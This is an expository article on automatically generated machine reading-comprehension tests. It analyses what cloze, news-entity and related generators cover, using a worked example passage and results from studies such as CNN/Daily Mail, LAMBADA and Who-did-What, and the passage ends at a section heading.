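# Automatically generated reading-comprehension tests: what cloze, knowledge-graph and simulated-world questions cover

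## What a generated reading test is, and what it means to cover a passage

A reading comprehension test for a machine has the same parts as one for a schoolchild: a passage, questions about it, a correct answer to each, and a score, usually the percentage of right answers. An item is one question with its passage and correct answer. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension*, write the task as a function, a = f(p, q), where the machine takes a passage p and a question q and returns an answer a. Researchers train the machine on one collection of items and test it on another.

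*Towards the Machine Comprehension of Text* (Burges, 2013) proposes that a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer any question about it that most native speakers could answer correctly. Those speakers must accept the machine's answer, and it must contain nothing irrelevant. Every actual test includes only a few of these questions to represent the rest, so how well it measures comprehension depends heavily on who or what chose them.

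For decades people chose the questions. Zeng and colleagues trace the field back to QUALM, a question-answering program from 1977, and to a 1999 collection of 120 stories at a third- to sixth-grade level. For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, $2.50 to write a short children's story with four multiple-choice questions. In one story a turtle named James empties the pudding shelves of a grocery store, and a question asks what he pulled off them. At least two of the four questions had to draw on more than one sentence. The stories were collected in two batches, which together contained 660 stories and 2,640 questions. For the larger batch, ten other workers rated each story and took its test, which brought the cost to $4.00 a story. A program that only compared the words of the question and of each candidate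 answer with the words of the story still got about 58% right on that batch, where guessing yields 25%.

Collections of this size were large enough to test a neural network but hardly large enough to train one. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) gave this as their reason for replacing the human writer with an algorithm. The algorithm turned the summaries attached to news articles into about 380,000 training questions from CNN and 879,000 from the Daily Mail. At MCTest's prices, a million questions would have cost about a million dollars, and at its median of 22 minutes per story, they would have taken over 90,000 hours to write. The same algorithm also produced the test questions, so it determined both what the systems were trained on and what counted as success.

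Automatic writing has since spread from training data to tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models published between 2018 and 2024 and found that 31.2% included material generated by a language model.

### A generator is a selection rule

A generator is a procedure that produces questions and answers about a text without a person writing each one. It has a source of facts, a rule for picking one, and a rule for turning that fact into a question. The main kinds of generator differ in all three.

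| Generator | Source of facts | Rule that picks one | Rule that makes the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze test | The sentences of the passage | Position in the text, or word class | Blank out the word |
| News cloze | A summary or a later sentence of the article | Any name of a person, place or organisation | Blank out the name |
| Knowledge graph | A database of facts stored as subject, relation, object | A chain of linked facts | Ask for the far end of the chain |
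| Simulated world | A program's record of characters, objects and places | A question type that the designer fixed | Fill in a sentence template |
| Language model | The passage, placed in the prompt | The model's choice, under instructions | The model's wording |

The middle rule matters most for what follows. A person writing a question can read the passage and decide what in it is important, but in most of these generators, whoever wrote the code made that decision once for every passage.

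### The content of a passage

To say what a generator leaves out, one needs an account of what was there. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, define the content of a passage as the information it expresses, implies or relies on. The definition is broad on purpose, because people seldom think to ask about what seems obvious to them, and the obvious may be exactly what a machine lacks. Take this passage:

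> Ana Reis left the Lisbon office at noon because the heating had failed. She took the signed contract to a café. Her colleague Tom Berg reached the office at one, found it empty and locked the door. That evening Ana asked Tom for the key.

A passage's content can be written as a list of propositions. A proposition is the smallest unit that can be true or false. *The development of dynamic perceptual simulations during sentence comprehension* (Hauf, Nieding and Seger, 2020) takes this definition from earlier research on text comprehension.

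Stated in the passage:

1. Ana left the office at noon.
2. The office is in Lisbon.
3. The heating had failed.
4. Ana left because the heating had failed.
5. Ana took the contract to a café.
6. The contract was signed.
7. Tom is Ana's colleague.
8. Tom reached the office at one.
9. Tom found the office empty.
10. Tom locked the door.
11. Ana asked Tom for the key that evening.

Implied by it:

12. The contract was not in the office at one.
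13. Tom has the key.
14. Ana was out when Tom arrived.
15. The heating failed before noon.
16. Ana asked for the key because she wanted to get into the office.

Relied on, so that the passage makes sense:

17. An unheated office gets cold.
18. People tend to leave a place that is too cold to work in.
19. A thing that someone has carried away is no longer where it was.
20. A locked door opens with a key.

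Some of the implied propositions are more certain than others. Number 14 follows almost logically from number 9, but number 16 is only the most likely reading, since Ana might have wanted the key for somebody else. Number 17 holds only in cold weather. The passage never mentions cold weather, but a reader assumes it is a winter day in Lisbon because otherwise the failed heating would be no reason to leave.

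### Reachable content and coverage

A very simple generator might take the sentences of the passage as its source, pick every expression of time, and turn each one into a question beginning with "When". From the passage about Ana and Tom, it produces three items: when Ana left the office, when Tom reached it, and when Ana asked for the key. These test propositions 1, 8 and 11. Running the generator again yields the same three items. A generator's reachable content is the part of the passage content that it could ever ask about. For this generator, that excludes why Ana left, where the contract is and who holds the key.

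Coverage is the share of the passage content that the questions test. Call the listed content C, the reachable part of it R, and the part that the questions actually test T. Then

coverage = |T| / |C|

where the bars mean "the number of propositions in". Because T lies inside R, coverage can never rise above |R| / |C|, however many questions the generator turns out. For the "When" generator the ceiling is 3 out of 20, or 15%.

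That figure depends on the list. Someone who counts only what the passage states divides by 11 and gets 27%. Someone who splits the first proposition into the fact that Ana left and the hour she left gets a lower figure again, because a question about when she left gives away that she did, so it tests only the hour. A weighted count would also differ, since whoever wants the contract back cares more about number 5 than number 7. None of these figures is wrong, but coverage can't be calculated until someone has listed the content, and a percentage can't be interpreted without that list.

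Published measures of coverage differ for this reason. In *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), coverage means how evenly the questions spread over the parts of a text. The organisers score how similar each question is in meaning to each stretch of text, and coverage is highest when every stretch gets equal attention. This takes little computation and needs no list of propositions, but it measures which parts of the text the questions touch rather than which facts they test. The three "When" questions touch three of the four sentences about Ana and Tom, so they would probably score well while missing 17 propositions. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) comes closer to using a list. In one of its metrics, a language model breaks source texts into minimal, self-contained facts and marks which of them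 an answer includes. The metric grades answers, not sets of questions, and counts only facts relevant to the question being answered. Its facts also come from the source texts, so background knowledge like propositions 17 to 20 would presumably not appear.

A set of good questions can still cover a passage poorly. *LongSumEval* (2026) uses generated questions to evaluate summaries of long documents. Human raters judged that 91.67% of its questions asked for key information and that 98% had an answer in the document, yet the study found the coverage of the documents limited. The raters judged one question at a time, and ratings of this kind cannot show what the whole set leaves out.

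A paper can also claim coverage without measuring it. *Question Generation for Assessing Early Literacy Reading Comprehension* (Yang, Shashidhar and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) describes a generator for children learning English that "ensures complete coverage of the underlying material". Its evaluation measured how closely the generated questions resembled ones that education experts had written about the same fairy tales. The generator received the expert's answer and the relevant piece of the story, so the experts had already decided what to ask about. The results therefore reflect the quality of the wording and do not test the claim of complete coverage.

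### Three levels at which readers represent a text

A list of propositions records what a passage conveys but doesn't show how deeply a reader has understood it. Psychologists distinguish three levels. The surface form is the exact wording. The textbase is the set of propositions in the text, regardless of wording. The situation model, or event model, represents the state of affairs the text describes: an empty, cold office with a locked door, a contract in a café across town, and a key in Tom's pocket. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, adopt the psychologist Walter Kintsch's account, in which a reader decodes the words, forms propositions and links neighbouring ones, and then integrates them into a coherent whole. Zwaan (2015), in *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension*, lists five dimensions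 along which readers connect events: time, space, the people and things involved, causes, and motives.

Experiments can distinguish the levels. *Video, text, and memory* (Demaree, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a standard method in which people say whether each of four kinds of test sentence was in the text. For Ana and Tom, a verbatim sentence would repeat one from the passage, a paraphrase would reword it, an inference would be "Tom had the key", and a wrong statement would be "Tom left the door open". People who accept the verbatim sentence and reject the paraphrase have remembered the wording. Accepting paraphrases more readily than inferences is a sign of the textbase, and accepting inferences more readily than wrong statements is a sign of the situation model.

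The three kinds of memory faded at different rates among the 649 students who took part. Memory for the wording changed little, since it is usually poor soon after reading. The textbase had weakened after a day and weakened further within the week, while the situation model showed no significant loss after one day and some after seven. This is good evidence that the levels are separate in people, but it does not show that machines have them. Sugawara and colleagues use the levels to describe what answering a question requires, and say explicitly that machines need not imitate human readers.

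The same proposition can produce an easy question or a deep one. A reader can answer "Who locked the door?" by finding the words "locked the door" and looking at what comes before them. "Who shut Ana out?" has the same answer and comes from the same sentence, but its wording doesn't match, so the reader has to connect the locked door with the evening request for the key.

A right answer also doesn't show how much someone has understood. In Zwaan's example, people hear that a high jumper jumped over a bar and injured his neck, and are asked how he injured it. Someone who knows nothing about the sport can correctly answer "by jumping over a bar." Someone who has watched high jumping gives the same answer, but also knows that jumpers go over backwards and that this one must have landed on his neck.

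### What a score is evidence of

A test score measures performance on particular items, but people quote it as a measure of an ability. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the ability the test is named for. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers use questionnaires to measure traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if the result and the capability were the same thing. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. Their review treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, so how the items were chosen affects which claims the score can support. In 12.3% of cases, the designers had used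 whatever datasets were readily available.

Sugawara and colleagues apply the psychologist Samuel Messick's six aspects of construct validity to reading tests. Two of them are directly relevant to generated questions. The content aspect concerns whether the items cover the skills of reading at all three levels and represent them fairly. The substantive aspect concerns whether a system has to use the intended process of comprehension to answer correctly. A test can do well on one and badly on the other. The three "When" questions about Ana and Tom would fall short on the content aspect even if no system could answer them without reading every word. A set of twenty questions, one for each proposition, would fall short on the substantive aspect if a system could find the answers by matching words.

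## Cloze tests that delete words by position or word class

The cloze procedure, which Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953, is the oldest of these generators and needs no computer. The test writer deletes every nth word of a passage, usually every fifth, and readers fill in the blanks. In the classic version, an answer is right only if it is the exact word the author used, so synonyms are marked wrong. Taylor took the name from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for mentally completing an unfinished but familiar shape. According to Pearson and Hamm (2006), in *Assessing reading from theories to classrooms*, Taylor thought that even writing a multiple-choice question was subjective, because someone had to choose what to ask about. Deleting words at a fixed interval removes that choice.

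Taylor designed the cloze procedure to measure how readable texts are. As McKamey (2006) explains in *Getting Closure on Cloze*, the reasoning was that a text must be easy if several people can restore its missing words, and hard if they can't. Early studies compared cloze results with other measures of readability and found correlations of .68, .95 and .96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. In 1956 Taylor argued that if a readable passage is one that people can understand, the same scores should also measure how well a reader has understood it.

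Both uses assume that mechanical deletion samples the text fairly. Artola González (1991) writes that the procedure was thought to give a representative sample of the text's elements. But those elements are words, and a representative sample of a passage's words does not necessarily cover its content fairly.

### Every fifth word of the passage about Ana and Tom

The passage from the previous section has 45 words, so the rule produces nine blanks:

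> Ana Reis left the ____ office at noon because ____ heating had failed. She ____ the signed contract to ____ café. Her colleague Tom ____ reached the office at ____, found it empty and ____ the door. That evening ____ asked Tom for the ____.

| Missing word | Proposition it touches | Where a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 2 | Nowhere in the passage |
| the | None | The grammar of the sentence |
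| took | 5 | The rest of the sentence |
| a | None | The grammar of the sentence |
| Berg | None | Nowhere in the passage |
| one | 8 | Nowhere, though it is probably after noon |
| locked | 10 | The rest of the sentence, roughly |
| Ana | 11 | The earlier sentences |
| key | 11 | The earlier sentences and general knowledge |

The blanks touch five of the 20 propositions, or 25%. Starting the count one word later puts blanks on "office", "heating" and "found", among others, which adds propositions 1, 3 and 9 and drops 2 and 10. Together, the five possible starting points reach all 11 stated propositions. The other nine are not stated in the passage, so coverage cannot exceed 55%.

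A blank can still depend on content that it doesn't directly test. To restore "key", a reader has to know that a locked door opens with a key (proposition 20) and, because "locked" is also missing, work out that somebody locked the door. In contrast, readers can only guess three of the nine missing words, "Lisbon", "Berg" and "one", however well they understand the passage.

### Whether readers look beyond the sentence

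Critics of cloze tests object that readers can fill most blanks without reading the rest of the passage. The most common words in English are function words such as "the", "of" and "and", so mechanical deletion removes many of them, and readers can usually restore them from the grammar of the same sentence. In the 45-word passage about Ana and Tom, "the" appears six times.

In 1982, Timothy Shanahan, Michael Kamil and Aileen Tobin tested whether readers use information from other sentences to fill a blank. If they do, changing the surrounding sentences should lower their scores. As Pearson and Hamm describe it, one version of the test put a passage's sentences in random order, another mixed sentences from different passages, and a third presented isolated sentences from different passages. Readers filled the blanks equally well in every condition. Pearson and Hamm call this perhaps the most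 damaging evidence against cloze as an index of comprehension.

Scrambling the sentences changes which words fall in every fifth position, so the researchers first lengthened or shortened each sentence until its word count was a multiple of five. William Henk replied in the same year that this editing probably disturbed the connections between sentences. If so, the unscrambled passage had already lost some of the connections that scrambling was supposed to destroy.

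Markham (1988), in *The Cloze Procedure and Intersentential Comprehension in College-Level German*, avoided the editing by letting the gap between blanks vary from seven to nine words. The 124 students had thirty minutes, a limit meant to keep them from putting scrambled sentences back in order. Students restored 34.0% of the exact words in the normal passage and 31.0% in the scrambled one. When synonyms counted, the scores were 62.5% and 59.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Markham also inserted five sentences from one passage into another on an unrelated subject, and students filled their blanks about as well there (46.1%, with synonyms allowed) as in the original (46.9%).

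Markham concluded that filling blanks is mainly a sentence-level task. The results with planted sentences support this better than those with scrambled sentences, because a scrambled passage still contains every clue, only in the wrong place. The finding of "no difference" after scrambling is also imprecise, because the scores vary enough that a true loss of six or seven percentage points on exact words would fit the data too.

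Other experiments did find that sentence order affects cloze scores. McKamey reports that Chihara, Oller and colleagues (1977) deleted every sixth word of one passage and every seventh of another, and that both native and non-native speakers did worse when the sentences were scrambled. Markham objects that the scrambled version in that study was a numbered list of sentences, which looked like a different task. *The Effect of Intersentential Constraints on Cloze Test Performance* (1987) tested fourth-graders, seventh-graders and adults, and sentence order mattered in only two of twelve test versions.

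These results conflict less than they seem to, because every study averaged over all the blanks in a passage, and only some blanks depend on other sentences. In the passage above, only "Ana" and "key" clearly do, and a drop in scores on two of the nine blanks is easy to miss in a total score. The averages are strong evidence that an ordinary cloze score doesn't measure understanding of a whole passage, but they don't show whether particular blanks can.

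### Choosing the deletions deliberately

The linguists Charles Alderson and Lyle Bachman proposed choosing which words to delete. A test writer who wants to measure understanding across sentences can delete words that depend on it, such as "key", and leave words like "the". Bachman sorted blanks by how much of the text a reader would need to fill them in, and concluded that deliberate deletion can measure understanding of the text as a whole. However, he alone judged how much of the text each blank required.

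McKamey compares two later studies in which readers thought aloud as they filled in the blanks. Miyuki Sasaki (1996) gave eight learners of English a test with every sixth word deleted, and most blanks required only information from the same clause. Junko Yamashita (2003) gave twelve people a test with deliberately chosen blanks, and the source they mentioned most often was text beyond the sentence. The comparison is rough because the studies had few readers and used different texts, but it fits the idea that the rule for choosing which words to delete determines what the test measures, even though the reader's task looks the same.

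Markham points out that with deliberate deletion, the blanks are no longer a representative sample of the words in the text. The test writer again decides what is worth asking, a decision Taylor wanted to remove.

Cloze scores correlate with scores on conventional reading tests, at about .54 to .95 among native speakers, but they also correlate with scores on almost every other language test. In two studies of second-language learners that McKamey cites, the correlations were .80 with reading comprehension, .82 with dictation, .71 with listening and .59 with vocabulary. Cloze tests may therefore measure general command of the language. McKamey's own study gave 48 learners nine tests, including a cloze test with deliberately chosen blanks. Grammar and reading scores predicted the cloze scores well, but tests of non-verbal reasoning and of completing visual patterns did not. This counts against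 Taylor's idea that filling a blank is like completing a shape.

Individual cloze tests also vary widely. Brown (2002), in *Do Cloze Tests Work?*, reports that across second-language studies their reliability, meaning how consistently a test measures whatever it measures, ranged from .13 to .96, and their correlations with other tests ranged from .06 to .91. The procedure is the same each time, so readers can infer little about a test's quality from knowing only that it is a cloze test.

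### The Children's Book Test

Machine-reading researchers kept the cloze format but changed the rule for choosing which word to delete. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2016) built the Children's Book Test with an algorithm that takes 21 consecutive sentences from a children's book. The first 20 are the passage. The algorithm deletes one name, common noun, verb or preposition from the 21st, and the reader picks the missing word from ten candidates of the same kind, all of which occur in the 21 sentences. This is close to what Alderson and Bachman recommended, except that nobody judges the individual blanks.

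By separating the word classes, the researchers could see which ones depended on the passage. They gave native speakers a sample of the questions, with and without the first 20 sentences, and tested several kinds of neural network. The last column below shows the results for an LSTM that had the full text. LSTMs were then a standard type of network for predicting the next word.

| Class of missing word | People, last sentence only | People, all 21 sentences | LSTM, all 21 sentences |
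|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 52.0% | 81.6% | 41.8% |
| Common nouns | 64.4% | 81.6% | 56.0% |
| Verbs | 71.6% | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| Prepositions | 67.6% | 70.8% | 79.1% |

Reading the first 20 sentences raised people's scores on names by almost 30 points and on prepositions by about three. The LSTM did better than people on prepositions and trailed them by 40 points on names. An average over all four word classes would therefore have mixed two abilities, completing a sentence and keeping track of a story, and hidden that the network lacked the second.

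That gap had closed by 2019, when OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-2 scored 89.1% on names and 93.3% on common nouns, above the human figures from three years earlier. The researchers found that the web text GPT-2 had learned from included *The Jungle Book*, one of the books in the test, so they gave results for a separate set of questions from other books.

The quality of a cloze question depends as much on its wrong answers as on which word is deleted. *Cloze Quality Estimation for Language Assessment* (Zhang, Mita and Komachi, 2023) took cloze questions from Chinese school examinations and replaced the experts' wrong answers with ones picked by several algorithms. Native speakers then judged whether each question tested a single ability, either grammar or reading. With wrong answers picked by the Children's Book Test's method, 70.4% of questions failed this check, compared with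 0.3% for the experts' wrong answers. The 70.4% figure overstates the problem for the original test, which draws its wrong answers from the story itself. Zhang and colleagues drew theirs from a general vocabulary, and such words are easier to rule out. The result still shows that matching the word class is too weak a rule on its own.

### LAMBADA

LAMBADA, which Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues published in 2016, addresses the objection that one sentence is enough to fill in the blank. Its passages come from novels, and the reader must supply the last word without a list of candidates. The researchers first required two people in turn to guess the word correctly from the whole passage. They then showed other people only the final sentence, and kept the passage only if ten guesses all failed.

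The passage about Ana and Tom might survive this filter. Given only "That evening Ana asked Tom for the ____", people would probably guess "time", "money" or "report", while someone who had read about the locked door would think of the key. Readers would need to use much more of the passage than they do for a typical cloze blank, but the item would test only one of the 20 propositions, the eleventh. LAMBADA therefore requires more understanding per answer than Taylor's procedure but loses most of the coverage. The filter also restricts the kind of passage, since it discards every text whose last word people can't work out, even if the text contains a lot to understand.

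The language models that the researchers tried in 2016 all scored below 1%. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3%, because the answer is often a name that has already occurred. In 2017 Chu, Wang and colleagues reached 49% with networks that could only choose a word from the passage. GPT-2 scored 52.7% in 2019. Most of its mistakes were words that could sensibly continue the sentence but not end it, and a simple filter that excluded very common words raised the score to 63.2%. GPT-3 reached 76.2% in 2020, then 86.4% when its prompt included a few solved examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, which made it clear that the answer should be exactly one word.

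Some of this progress had little to do with understanding stories, since the filter and the solved examples each added about ten points without changing the model, just by indicating what kind of answer was wanted. Reports on newer models mostly leave out both tests, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 lists neither. The results from 2019 and 2020 are best read as a lower limit on what current models could score.

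### Wrong answers that diagnose a child's mistake

A blank can also be informative when the reader gets it wrong. Mostow and Jang (2012), in *Generating Diagnostic Multiple Choice Comprehension Cloze Questions*, describe DQGen, a generator for a computer tutor that listens to children reading aloud. DQGen removes the last word of a paragraph, so that the child can read normally up to that point, and offers the right answer alongside three wrong ones. In one paragraph, about cells that protect the body, the final sentence reads "That helps your body find and kill ____". The choices are:

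- "are", which is ungrammatical. A child who picks it has missed an error of syntax.
- "intestines", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Picking it suggests that the child has not worked out the meaning of the sentence.
- "terrorists", which makes sense in that sentence but not in a paragraph about germs. Picking it suggests that the child has not connected the sentence with the ones before.
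- "germs", the right answer.

The third kind is the hardest to produce. DQGen looks in a large collection of phrases from the web for words that often follow "find and kill". It then scores how well each candidate fits the earlier sentences, using

Pr(c, k | w) ∝ Pr(c, k) × Pr(w₁ | c, k) × … × Pr(wₙ | c, k)

Here c is the candidate, k is the last content word before the blank ("kill"), and w₁ to wₙ are the content words earlier in the paragraph. The formula multiplies the frequency of the pair "kill" and "terrorists" by how often each earlier word appears near that pair in a large collection of English texts. DQGen favours candidates with the lowest scores, because a good wrong answer of this kind should fit the sentence but clash with the paragraph.

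In a pilot with 13 questions about germs, eight judges sorted the answer choices by type without knowing which type each was meant to be. They agreed with DQGen on 91% of the ungrammatical answers and 63% of the nonsensical ones, but only 32% of the plausible ones. Their most frequent comment was that a question could be answered without the preceding text, which critics had also said of Taylor's blanks.

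A later version of DQGen did better. In *Developing, evaluating, and refining an automatic generator*, Mostow, Huang and colleagues (2017) collected 200 responses from 24 schoolchildren, of which 130 were right. The children chose the plausible wrong answer 27 times, the nonsensical one 22 times and the ungrammatical one 14 times, and gave no answer seven times. This is the expected order, though the gap between 27 and 22 is small. Each child made about three mistakes on average, too few to tell which kind of difficulty any one child has. DQGen was slightly worse than human writers at producing plausible wrong answers, the only kind that tests understanding across sentences.

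### Predicting a word and understanding a passage

While building DQGen, Mostow and Jang noticed that the candidates with the highest scores on the formula were often surprisingly good answers to the question, although the formula only counts which words appear near each other and doesn't record who did what. Such a formula would probably give "key" the highest score for the last word about Ana and Tom, because "key" often occurs near "locked" and "door". It would be just as likely to do so if the third sentence ended "and never locked the door", since the same words would still be there. A person who understood that version would have no reason to expect a key.

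Readers can also understand a passage without being able to restore its deleted words. Someone who can explain why Ana left, where the contract is and who can open the office may still write "carried" where the passage has "took", and cannot know that Tom's surname is Berg. The advanced students in Markham's study, who were native or near-native speakers of German, restored only 51.4% of the exact words but scored 85.0% when synonyms counted. Accepting synonyms removes much of the penalty for paraphrasing, but someone then has to decide which words are close enough.

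## News questions that hide a named entity

A generator that hides only names avoids most of the trouble with synonyms, because people and places rarely have interchangeable names. Hermann and colleagues built their CNN and Daily Mail questions this way. They also took the sentence with the blank from a summary of the article rather than from the article itself, so the reader has to find the same information worded differently in the article.

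### From an article to a question

Both news sites print a few bullet points with each article, usually three to five. The bullets mostly reword the article instead of copying its sentences. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It takes the article as the passage and each bullet as raw material for questions.
2. Software finds the names in both and links the mentions that refer to the same thing, so that "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" count as one entity.
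3. The algorithm replaces each entity with a numbered marker, such as ent212.
4. It hides one marker in a bullet and asks which one is missing. A bullet with three names yields three questions.
5. It drops questions whose answer never occurs in the article, and articles of more than 2,000 words and punctuation marks.
6. It reshuffles the marker numbers every time a system loads the item.

One Daily Mail article concerns the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, whom the BBC dropped after investigating an attack on a producer. One of its bullet points becomes the question "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says", where X stands for ent193, the producer Oisin Tymon. The software also gives separate markers to the BBC, the programme *Top Gear* and even the adjective "British".

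The roughly 1.26 million training questions come from about 90,000 CNN articles and 197,000 Daily Mail articles, a little over four questions per article. The articles average about 30 sentences and 26 different entities, so a system that guesses at random is nearly always wrong.

### Why the markers change every time

The markers are meant to stop a system from answering from general knowledge. Hermann and colleagues give the example of the headline "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" A program using only statistics on which words tend to follow one another would answer "cancer" without using the article.

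The markers get new numbers each time a question is loaded, so a network gains nothing by memorizing which ones go together. If Clarkson were ent212 in every article, a network could learn over thousands of questions that ent212 goes with the BBC's marker, and use that instead of reading. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes the markers as pointers that presumably have no meaning of their own. They show that two mentions refer to the same person, but not who that person is.

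A system can need the article to answer these questions without needing to understand it, so Hermann and colleagues went too far in concluding that a score on them "truly measures reading comprehension capability". One of their comparison programs lines up the blank with each marker in the article and adds up how far the question's words are from their nearest matches. It doesn't use the words' meanings, yet it correctly answered 50.9% of the CNN questions and 55.5% of the Daily Mail ones. Their best neural networks reached 63.8% and 69.0%.

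The markers also remove knowledge that a careful reader would use. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model got a question about solar eclipses wrong after software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location placeholders. With those names gone, the wrong answer looked about as plausible as the right one. If a passage's content includes the knowledge it relies on, anonymisation deletes part of that content.

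### What a hidden name can ask about Ana and Tom

This generator rests on two assumptions, that an editor's summary marks what matters in an article and that hiding a name is a good enough way to ask about it. The second is much harder to defend than the first. Editors write the summary bullets to give hurried readers the main points, so trusting them is reasonable for news. It also brings back human judgement, although the editors were writing for news readers, not choosing test questions.

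An editor might summarise the passage about Ana and Tom as "Tom Berg locks Ana Reis out of Lisbon office after heating fails". With markers, and in the lower case that the software produces, the passage reads:

> ent3 left the ent1 office at noon because the heating had failed. she took the signed contract to a café. her colleague ent2 reached the office at one, found it empty and locked the door. that evening ent3 asked ent2 for the key.

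The bullet has three names, so it yields three questions. In "X locks ent3 out of ent1 office after heating fails", the question is who locked the door. Hiding ent3 makes the question who was locked out, and hiding ent1 makes it where the office is. Counted generously, the three questions test propositions 2, 10 and 14, or 15% of the list. The question about the office's location takes almost no reading, because only one marker in the passage stands next to the word "office".

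| What a person might ask | Answer | Can a hidden name ask it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who locked the door? | Tom | Yes |
| Who was locked out? | Ana | Yes |
| Where is the office? | Lisbon | Yes |
| When did Ana leave? | At noon | No, the answer is a time |
| Why did she leave? | The heating had failed | No, the answer is a cause |
| Where did she take the contract? | To a café | No, the café has no name |
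| Was the contract in the office at one? | No, Ana had taken it | No, the answer is an implied fact |

The bullet includes the cause of Ana's departure, but all three questions give it away. A different bullet could cover more of the passage. "X has the key" would test an implied proposition, number 13, if an editor had inferred it and written it down. But the reader would still only be choosing among Ana, Tom and Lisbon, and a system could get every such question right without modeling why anyone did anything.

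### What 100 of the questions required

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, picked 100 CNN questions at random and worked out by hand what each one required. They also tested two of their own systems on these questions. One was a conventional classifier that ranks the markers by eight kinds of clue, such as how often a marker occurs and whether the words beside it match those beside the blank. The other was a simplified version of one of Hermann's neural networks.

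| What the question required | Questions | Classifier right | Neural network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the words around the blank | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing would help: the software had linked names wrongly | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous, or too hard for a person | 17 | 2 | 1 |

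In a typical paraphrase question, X understands why a player won't take part in his tournament. In the article, X says that the player rang to tell him he would not be playing there. Answering the question takes some grasp of meaning, but the reader needs only one sentence of the article. In psychologists' terms for reading, most of the answerable questions test the surface form or the textbase, and very few need a situation model.

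Hermann and colleagues wrote that most of their questions required several sentences, but gave no count. Chen and colleagues found that two in 100 did. The classification may explain part of the difference, because a question that fitted two categories went into the one higher up the table. The markers probably explain part of it too, because linking a person's mentions across an article is a large part of understanding it, and the software has done much of that before the system processes the article.

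When the software gets the links wrong, a correct answer can count as a mistake. In one article that Hermann and colleagues examined, Kate Middleton and the Duchess of Cambridge had separate markers. The question asked who had a son with her husband, and their network chose one marker while the answer key had the other. Another question asked where a car bomb had gone off, and the network named the province instead of the city, which was true but also counted as wrong.

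On the full CNN test the classifier scored 67.9%, better than any of Hermann's networks. The most important clue was the match between neighbouring words. Without it, the score on the development questions fell from 67.1% to 60.5%. Chen and colleagues also note that a network by Hill, Bordes and colleagues reached 66.8% using only the five words around the blank and around each candidate. The neural network that Chen and colleagues built scored 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the Daily Mail.

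They put the ceiling for CNN near 75% because 25 of the 100 questions were broken or too hard. The estimate is rough because, with a sample of 100, the true share of bad questions could easily be eight points higher or lower, and systems sometimes guess the answers to bad questions correctly, as the neural network did four times. Averaging the predictions of five networks gave 77.6%, slightly above the estimated ceiling. Still, the single network answered 70 of the 75 sound questions, so a better system had little left to gain. By 2016, a year after publication, scores on the CNN test could hardly distinguish a system that matches single sentences from one that understands an article.

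### Two ways to make the questions harder

Two later tests also hide a name but change where the sentence comes from. They are *Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016), which is built from newswire articles, and *ReCoRD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018). Both leave the real names in the text.

| | CNN and Daily Mail | Who-did-What | ReCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the blank | A summary bullet | The opening of another article on the same event | A later sentence of the same article |
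| Hidden item | Any name | A person | Any name |
| People's score | Not measured | 84% | 91.7 |
| Best system at publication | 63.8% and 69.0% | 65% | 46.7 |

The ReCoRD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

#### A second article on the same event

For Who-did-What, the algorithm takes the first sentence of an article and deletes a person's name and any description attached to it. It deletes all of "Apple founder Steve Jobs", for example, because "Apple founder" would reveal the answer. A search engine then looks for another article, published within two weeks, that mentions the same person. The algorithm rejects that article if any sentence shares more than 78% of its words with the question, or repeats the five words on either side of the blank. The reader chooses among two to five people named in the second article.

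In one question, Chile's President Eduardo Frei will hand over his office to X. The passage is about the former dictator Augusto Pinochet and mentions Ricardo Lagos as president-elect. No sentence in the quoted passage describes the handover, so the reader has to know what a president-elect is.

The algorithm also identifies what matters differently. It relies on the opening sentence of a news report instead of an editor's summary, on the assumption that this sentence contains people and events that other reports also discuss. Its questions cover less, however, because only people can be answers. The passage about Ana and Tom could never produce a question, because the question must mention a second person from the passage and the algorithm removes that person from the choices, which would leave only one name.

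Onishi and colleagues also removed 49.9% of their questions to make four simple strategies less effective. Choosing the person the passage mentions most often was right 61% of the time before the removal and 33% after, about the same as guessing. The removal makes the test harder to cheat on, but it also changes what the test covers, because it discards many questions whose answer is the person the article mentions most, who is usually the person the article is about.

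The filtering and the independent wording lowered the scores. Chen's network scored 64%, down from 73% on CNN, although it had about three candidates to choose from instead of 26. A larger, less strictly filtered training set raised its score by one point. Two people answered 84 of 100 sample questions correctly, and Onishi and colleagues attributed most of the remaining errors to software that misread names and grammar.

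#### A later sentence of the same article

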